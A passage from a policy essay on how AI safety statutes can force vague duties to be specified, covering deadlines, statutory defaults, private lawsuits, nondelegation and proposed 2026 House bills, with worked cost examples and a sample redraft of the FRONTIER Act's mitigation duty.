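Enforcement capacity explains more of this record than the laws' wording does. The two laws with the broadest language produced the most serious action against developers, while agencies missed deadlines that were exact to the day. Perez's study supports this. In it, two language models from different companies classified 1,213 incidents in which AI had caused harm, and in about 80 percent nobody had stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped it, the usual obstacle was a missing legal power or institution for informational, economic and social harms, and a lack of technical means for physical harms and AI agents. The exact shares call for some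 caution because they rest on the models' judgments about what might have happened.

Vagueness still matters when the regulated company gets to decide what the open words mean, as New York's employers do when they judge whether their tools fall under the law, and as OpenAI did with its framework. It also matters when a law is new and no case has established what its words mean. The FTC has had most of a century to build up precedents, but SB 53 is eleven months old, so its first prosecutor will have to risk losing.

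The laws' different ages also weaken the comparison. Attorneys general may prefer older laws because they know them, and they might start using SB 53 once its rules are familiar. Looking at SB 53 again in several years would be a fairer test. If California has given the attorney general more AI specialists by then and there are still no cases, the law's wording will be a more likely explanation.

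### Companies that comply out of caution

Even a duty that nobody has enforced can change what companies do, because they have to guess whether someone will. In *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984), John Calfee and Richard Craswell showed that an uncertain standard can lead a company to do either more or less than the law requires. It may do more because extra care reduces the chance that a judge will find against it, or less if it expects to go unpunished.

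An example with invented figures shows how this depends on enforcement. A developer can run 5, 10 or 20 safety tests, at $1 million each. If the state investigates and wins, the developer loses $100 million. Under a duty of reasonable care, its lawyers think a judge would find 5 tests inadequate with a probability of 90 percent, 10 tests with 50 percent, and 20 tests with 10 percent. Write *e* for the chance of an investigation. The expected cost, in millions of dollars, is then

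- 5 + 90*e* for 5 tests
- 10 + 50*e* for 10 tests
- 20 + 10*e* for 20 tests

Now suppose that the law instead requires exactly 10 tests. Running 5 costs 5 + 100*e*, because the state is sure to win if it investigates, and running 10 costs 10 with no further risk. The cheapest choice in each case is:

| Chance of an investigation | Tests under "reasonable care" | Tests under the exact duty |
|---|---|---|
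| Below 5 percent | 5 | 5 |
| 5 to 12.5 percent | 5 | 10 |
| 12.5 to 25 percent | 10 | 10 |
| Above 25 percent | 20 | 10 |

When investigations are very rare, the developer ignores both duties, so the wording makes no difference. When they are fairly rare, only the exact duty works. When they are common, the open duty leads to twice as many tests as the exact one. Whether that is good depends on whether the extra tests catch a dangerous model or only delay a safe one.

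Employers in New York seem to have acted as if an investigation were unlikely, and after the state audit DLA Piper advised them to prepare for stricter enforcement. Developers now face much closer attention. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. If the investigation does lead to design changes, an 88-year-old phrase will have affected AI models without any court deciding what it requires of them.

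## Ways of drafting that force the details to be written

The FTC has had since 1938 to define "unfair." Sponsors of an AI duty can't wait that long, and they often don't know what "adequate" should require. They can still write the law so that someone has to define the term by a set date, or so that delay harms the people who would otherwise welcome it. Congress has tried several ways of doing this over the past half century, and some worked much better than others.

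### Deadlines

Legislators can set a deadline for a rule without knowing what the rule should say, but agencies often miss these deadlines. In 1985 the Environmental and Energy Study Institute, a Washington policy group, found that the Environmental Protection Agency had met only 14 percent of the deadlines Congress had given it. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law on financial regulation, 279 deadlines for new rules had passed by July 2013, and regulators had missed 172 of them, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In both cases, Congress gave many deadlines to the same few offices, so an agency with a single AI rule to write might do better.

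When an agency misses a deadline, people harmed by the delay can ask a federal court to order it to act. Courts disagree about how strictly to enforce deadlines. The federal appeals court in Denver has held that a judge must enforce a deadline Congress wrote into law. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., also considers the agency's other work. In 1991 it agreed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had broken a 180-day limit for reviewing generic drugs made by Barr Laboratories, but it refused to order the FDA to act, because an order would only have moved Barr ahead of other companies in the queue.

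Winning such a case doesn't guarantee a good decision. In 2004 the Supreme Court explained that if a law sets a deadline but leaves the content to the agency, a court can make the agency act but can't tell it what to decide. A judge could thus force the Commerce Department to publish testing rules for AI, and the rules might still be useless.

Rushing to meet a deadline can also do harm. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before its review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some of it but stood by their conclusion. Haste could harm AI rules more than drug reviews, because the FDA already has an established way to test drugs, the clinical trial. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026),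 a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, points out that the proposal's main requirements, including evaluations of severe risk and outside audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. It describes the proposal as a sequence of steps presented as a list of duties. A drafter who accepts this would set one deadline for the test methods and a later one for the results a model must achieve.

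In early December 2026, without any new statute, the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Developers may well comply after seeing what happened to Anthropic's models in June, but fining those that miss the deadline would require a law.

### What happens if the agency does nothing

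A deadline without consequences favors those who prefer the status quo. A statutory default changes that because it is a rule, written into the law, that takes effect if the agency misses the deadline.

The best-known defaults are in the hazardous-waste amendments of 1984. Many members of Congress distrusted the EPA, whose head had resigned the year before in a scandal over toxic-waste cleanup. They wanted companies to stop burying untreated waste but didn't know how thoroughly companies should treat each kind. So Congress banned land disposal of hazardous waste unless the EPA set treatment standards, and gave it a series of dates:

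- November 1986 for solvents and dioxins
- July 1987 for a list of wastes that California already restricted
- August 1988, June 1989 and May 1990 for everything else, in three batches

If either of the first two batch dates was missed, companies could still use a landfill, provided it met modern technical requirements and they certified that they had no practical alternative. After May 1990, a complete ban would cover any listed waste that still had no standard. Lawyers call the first kind of default a soft hammer and the second a hard hammer.

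The EPA, which had missed most of its earlier deadlines, issued the main standards on schedule, though it left some wastes in the first two batches to the soft hammer. The ban probably helped by making companies want the rules. A chemical manufacturer had previously saved money for every month without a rule, but now it needed the rule to stay in business, so it had a reason to send the EPA data instead of objections. The speed did not guarantee sound rules. In 1992 a federal appeals court threw out parts of the last batch that let companies dilute some wastes they should have treated.

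Congress can also choose a default so harsh that nobody expects it to last. In 1970 it required a cut in car emissions, which it postponed in 1974 and again in 1977, when carmakers were about to start building cars that they could not legally sell. The 1984 amendments avoided this problem partly by letting the EPA delay a ban for up to two years where the country lacked the capacity to treat a waste.

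The direction of the default matters as much as its severity. Under a 1976 law on toxic substances, a company could start making a new chemical after 90 days unless the EPA stepped in. In 2016 Congress reversed this default, so companies now have to wait for the EPA's decision. GAO found that from 2017 to 2022 the EPA finished fewer than one in ten of these reviews within 90 days. The new default therefore delays harmless chemicals along with dangerous ones.

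| If the agency does nothing | Who gains from delay | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rules stay in force | Companies that would have to comply | An ordinary deadline |
| The company may sell its product | The company | New chemicals before 2016 |
| The product stays off the market | Competitors and opponents of the product | New chemicals since 2016 |
| The agency's draft becomes binding | Anyone who prefers the draft to the likely final rule | A 1990 law on food labels |
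| An existing practice becomes illegal | Opponents of the practice | The 1984 waste amendments |

A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would bar anyone from putting an advanced AI system into interstate or foreign commerce until it met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the testing program, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. If the department missed its deadline, developers might have no way to meet the criteria, which would in effect ban new systems.

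The same bill would give the department 360 days to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing or a new agency. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, published by MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, welcomes the requirement as a push for Congress to act. The plan would give legislators better information than they have now, but they wouldn't have to vote on it.

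### Letting private parties sue

A private right of action lets the people a law protects enforce it themselves. They can sue a company for damages or, as several environmental laws allow, ask a court to order an agency to take overdue action. These two kinds of suit have very different costs.

Illinois shows how powerful damages can be. Its 2008 law on biometric data requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or scans of faces. Anyone whose data a company takes without consent can claim $1,000 for a careless violation or $5,000 for a reckless one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case. Texas passed a similar law soon afterwards but let only its attorney general sue, and he brought the first case in 2022. (He then won a settlement of $1.4 billion from Facebook's parent company, so one determined official can also be expensive.)

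The Illinois law also shows how much damages can grow when a statute doesn't specify how to count violations. In 2023 the state's highest court ruled that every scan was a separate violation. The restaurant chain White Castle, whose staff used fingerprints to log in to their computers, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The following year legislators limited each person to one award of damages.

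Written consent, however, is an exact duty. If private parties could sue over a vaguer duty such as "adequate" mitigation, juries would decide case by case what was adequate, and developers might not learn the answer for years. Farhang's finding that Congress writes more detail where private parties can sue suggests that legislators know this. Federal courts also require a concrete injury, so a person whom a reckless developer exposed to a small risk of a pandemic would probably have no case there until the pandemic occurred.

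Some House members want to take this approach anyway. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages.

### Thresholds that someone has to revisit

An agency may never use a power to change a number, such as the one in early versions of California's SB 53. A stronger provision requires the agency to review the number on a schedule and publish its decision. The Clean Air Act, for example, requires the EPA to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years. The EPA set a limit for lead in 1978 and did not change it for 30 years, though evidence of harm to children had been accumulating. The EPA acted only after environmentalists used their right to sue over the missed reviews and a court ordered the agency to finish one. In 2008, it made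 the limit ten times stricter.

An AI law could also tie duties to a more direct measure of danger than computing power. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a scale of AI hazard levels, based on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels, with stronger safeguards at each higher level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and technical, defense, intelligence and health agencies would publish it within six months. Biologists can usually assign a known virus to a level because they know how it spreads and whether a treatment exists. Regulators would need comparable knowledge about an AI model they had first seen a month earlier, or the levels would be no more precise than "acceptable" and "unacceptable."

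### Earmarked money and expiry dates

An agency needs staff to write the rules a law requires. Congress has sometimes made the regulated companies pay for the staff. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees that it can spend only on reviewing drugs. The agency hired more reviewers, and by 2001 it approved a typical new drug in about half the time it had needed in 1993. Companies now pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs, and critics worry that relying on their money will make the agency want to please them.

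The fee program also expires every five years unless Congress renews it, which gives Congress a regular chance to change the terms. Congress has renewed the program each time because neither drug companies nor patients want to wait longer for approvals. An expiry date is much more dangerous to a program whose beneficiaries are unorganized.

Even a law with broad support may lapse by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyberattacks, lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025 during a government shutdown. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the June draft of the Great American AI Act would extend it through fiscal year 2035.

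That draft also limits its preemption of state AI laws to three years. The limit is useful because developers would want Congress to renew preemption, and safety advocates could demand a clearer conduct standard in return. But the commerce secretary's power to set thresholds for catastrophic risk also lasts only three years, so it would lapse just when legislators most needed to know whether it had worked.

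Many safety advocates disliked even temporary preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

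### Would stricter courts make legislatures write more?

These devices work only if legislators choose to use them. Some judges and scholars would rather have courts require detail through the nondelegation doctrine, which bars a legislature from handing over too much of its lawmaking power. The Supreme Court asks only whether Congress has given the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it has struck down federal laws under the doctrine in only two cases, both in 1935. Supporters of a stricter test argue that it would force legislators to make the hard choices themselves.

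State courts offer a way to test the nondelegation doctrine, because some have enforced it much more often than the Supreme Court has. In *If We Build It, Will They Legislate?*, Walters and Ash (2023) assembled one dataset of state laws and another of state supreme courts' nondelegation decisions. They measured delegation in several ways, including explicit grants of power and vague or merely hopeful language.

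Their first method compares each state with itself over time and removes changes that affected all states in the same year. Suppose, with invented figures, that delegation falls by 5 percent in Ohio after a strict ruling and by 3 percent in the other states over the same period. The estimated effect of the ruling would be the remaining 2 percentage points. They also followed the laws in the years before and after a decision to check whether any change began only after it.

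Some of their measures showed less delegation after a court enforced the doctrine, but the effect was small. Their best estimate is that these decisions explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in delegation, similar to several other influences. But they also found some evidence that legislatures used more vague language after a strict ruling. A legislature that can no longer write "the agency shall set the limit" may instead write "reasonable" and leave the limit undefined.

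The study is limited evidence about AI legislation. Courts don't issue strict rulings at random. A court may act just when its legislature has delegated unusually often, and delegation would then probably decline somewhat anyway. State legislatures also tend to have fewer staff than Congress. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect that stricter judges would lead to precise AI duties.

Congress may also respond to a demand for clarity by doing nothing. Walters and Ash give the example of the federal ban on evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. In June 2021 Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that extending the ban would require clear authorization from Congress. Congressional leaders failed to pass a law and asked the White House to extend the ban under existing law. The Supreme Court then struck down the extension.

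Bull (2025) makes the opposing case in *The Once and Future Legislature*, written for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm that goes to court to limit the power of agencies. He examined the statutes behind the major regulations that agencies issued in 2014 and 2018, and concluded that Congress had given at least reasonably detailed instructions about half the time. Where it hadn't, it had often told the agency how to work out the details, for example by consulting an expert committee. He therefore argues that Congress can do better and that the Supreme Court should require it to.

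His evidence rebuts the claim that Congress is incapable of detail, but it doesn't show that a court could make Congress provide it, which is what Walters and Ash tested. He also asks for little detail. He accepts that Congress will almost never set the amount of lead allowed in drinking water, and thinks it should instead decide in general terms how much to regulate, such as by requiring that a rule's safety benefits exceed its costs. By that standard, the FRONTIER Act's requirement that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk might already be specific enough, although nobody knows how to apply it.

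The Supreme Court has so far not taken Bull's advice. In June 2025 it voted six to three to uphold a law that lets the Federal Communications Commission collect from phone companies whatever amount is "sufficient" to subsidize service in poor and rural areas. The challengers had wanted Congress to set a number or a rate, but the Court accepted an open-ended word even in a law about money.

### The House proposals of November 2026

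On November 19, 2026, House members announced two plans that use several of these devices. Lori Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, which she had introduced with Jay Obernolte in July, and three other representatives published an outline of a new bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act.

Trahan's revisions address two weaknesses in the original bill. They add corrective orders, so the government could respond when a developer's safeguards fall short instead of only recording the auditor's opinion. They also provide for assigned evaluators, who would have less to lose by being strict than an auditor chosen by the developer. The revised bill still contains no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues, so the government would have to determine what was wrong with a particular company's safeguards for each corrective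 order.

The third change shows that a drafting device can lose a bill votes. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version as a uniform national standard that would avoid a patchwork of state rules. The new version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte, a Republican, is not formally a sponsor, though Trahan says they are still talking. The coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation had urged Congress in September to set a federal floor and let states go further. A floor helps get the details of a duty written, because a state can define "acceptable" if the federal agency never does.

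The SAFE AI Act's sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and it too would let states adopt stronger rules. The sponsors published draft text on December 2, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

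Under that bill, the government would set safety standards for models, and its own evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the company used or released them. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The government's testing center could also make companies specify and respect "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the current ones and think this provision could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Congress would not have to choose a number itself, because the testing center could require companies to set one.

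Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months. If the largest models keep doubling their computing power every six months, they will use eight times as much by then. The commerce secretary's power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost at once, so the government would rely on its broadest discretion until the detailed standards arrived. A numerical trigger would narrow that discretion somewhat. Anthropic's own draft bill, described in The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), would let the government block a model that risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

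Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Releases would be banned by default, as under the law on new chemicals since 2016, so a slow agency would delay safe models too.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and will face a Republican president. Epstein and O'Halloran's data suggest that Congress delegates less under divided government, yet all three bills would give large powers to the president's commerce secretary. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bills in the new Congress, and the later versions may contain more numbers.

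### A duty redrafted

A simplified version of the duty in the FRONTIER Act reads, "A large developer shall maintain mitigation adequate to the catastrophic risk of each model." The redraft below keeps that sentence and adds three clauses, which assign most of the work to the bill's new under secretary of commerce.

1. **Deadline.** Within 12 months, the under secretary shall issue a rule that lists, for each type of catastrophe, the tests a developer must run and the results that require it to add safeguards or withhold the model.
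2. **Default.** If no such rule is in force after 12 months, a developer may release a new model only after an evaluator assigned by the under secretary has run the tests in the developer's own framework and the model has passed them. If no rule is in force after 18 months, no large developer may release a new frontier model until there is one.
3. **Enforcer.** The Attorney General may seek up to $1 million for each day that mitigation is inadequate. Any person whom the delay harms may sue the under secretary to obtain an overdue rule, but not for damages. Fees from large developers shall pay for the evaluators.

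The deadline would lose few votes, since legislators can support a date without agreeing on the tests. It would also make the first rule somewhat less accurate. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, argues that experts still can't say when they have tested a model enough to call it safe, and twelve months may not change that. The first rule would contain the tests that exist by then, and the under secretary would have to revise it.

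The default is where the votes would go. Suppose, with invented figures, that the under secretary has a 40 percent chance of missing the 18-month date and would then be four months late on average. If five developers each lose $300 million for every month they can't release a model, the expected cost of the ban is

0.4 × 4 × 5 × $300 million = $2.4 billion.

The milder default would cost far less than the ban. If each of the five companies released two models during the six months and each evaluation cost $5 million, the total would be $50 million. Industry's allies would fight the ban but might accept the evaluations. The ban could also pressure the under secretary into publishing a weak rule on the last day, so the first clause specifies what the rule must contain. Companies and safety groups would then argue in court about whether a weak rule meets those requirements.

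The penalty would also meet resistance because it fines developers directly for inadequate safeguards, which the original FRONTIER Act avoids. Until the rule exists, a developer could argue that it had no fair notice of what "adequate" means. After that, most litigation should be about whether the rule was arbitrary, and one ruling on that would cover every developer.

| Addition | Cost in votes | Cost in accuracy | Cost in litigation |
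|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Low | Tests may be immature | Challenges to a hasty rule |
| Assigned evaluators after 12 months | Moderate | The developer's own tests may be weak | Disputes over whether a model passed |
| Ban after 18 months | High | The agency may issue a thin rule, and safe models may wait | Immediate suits from developers |
| Fine for inadequate mitigation | High | Developers may withhold useful models out of caution | Fair-notice defenses until the rule exists |
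| Suits to obtain the rule | Low to moderate | Judges may hurry the agency | More cases against the government, none for damages |

A sponsor without enough votes could drop the ban and keep the rest. The under secretary would then have less to fear from missing the deadline, but an evaluator not chosen by the developer would still assess every new model.
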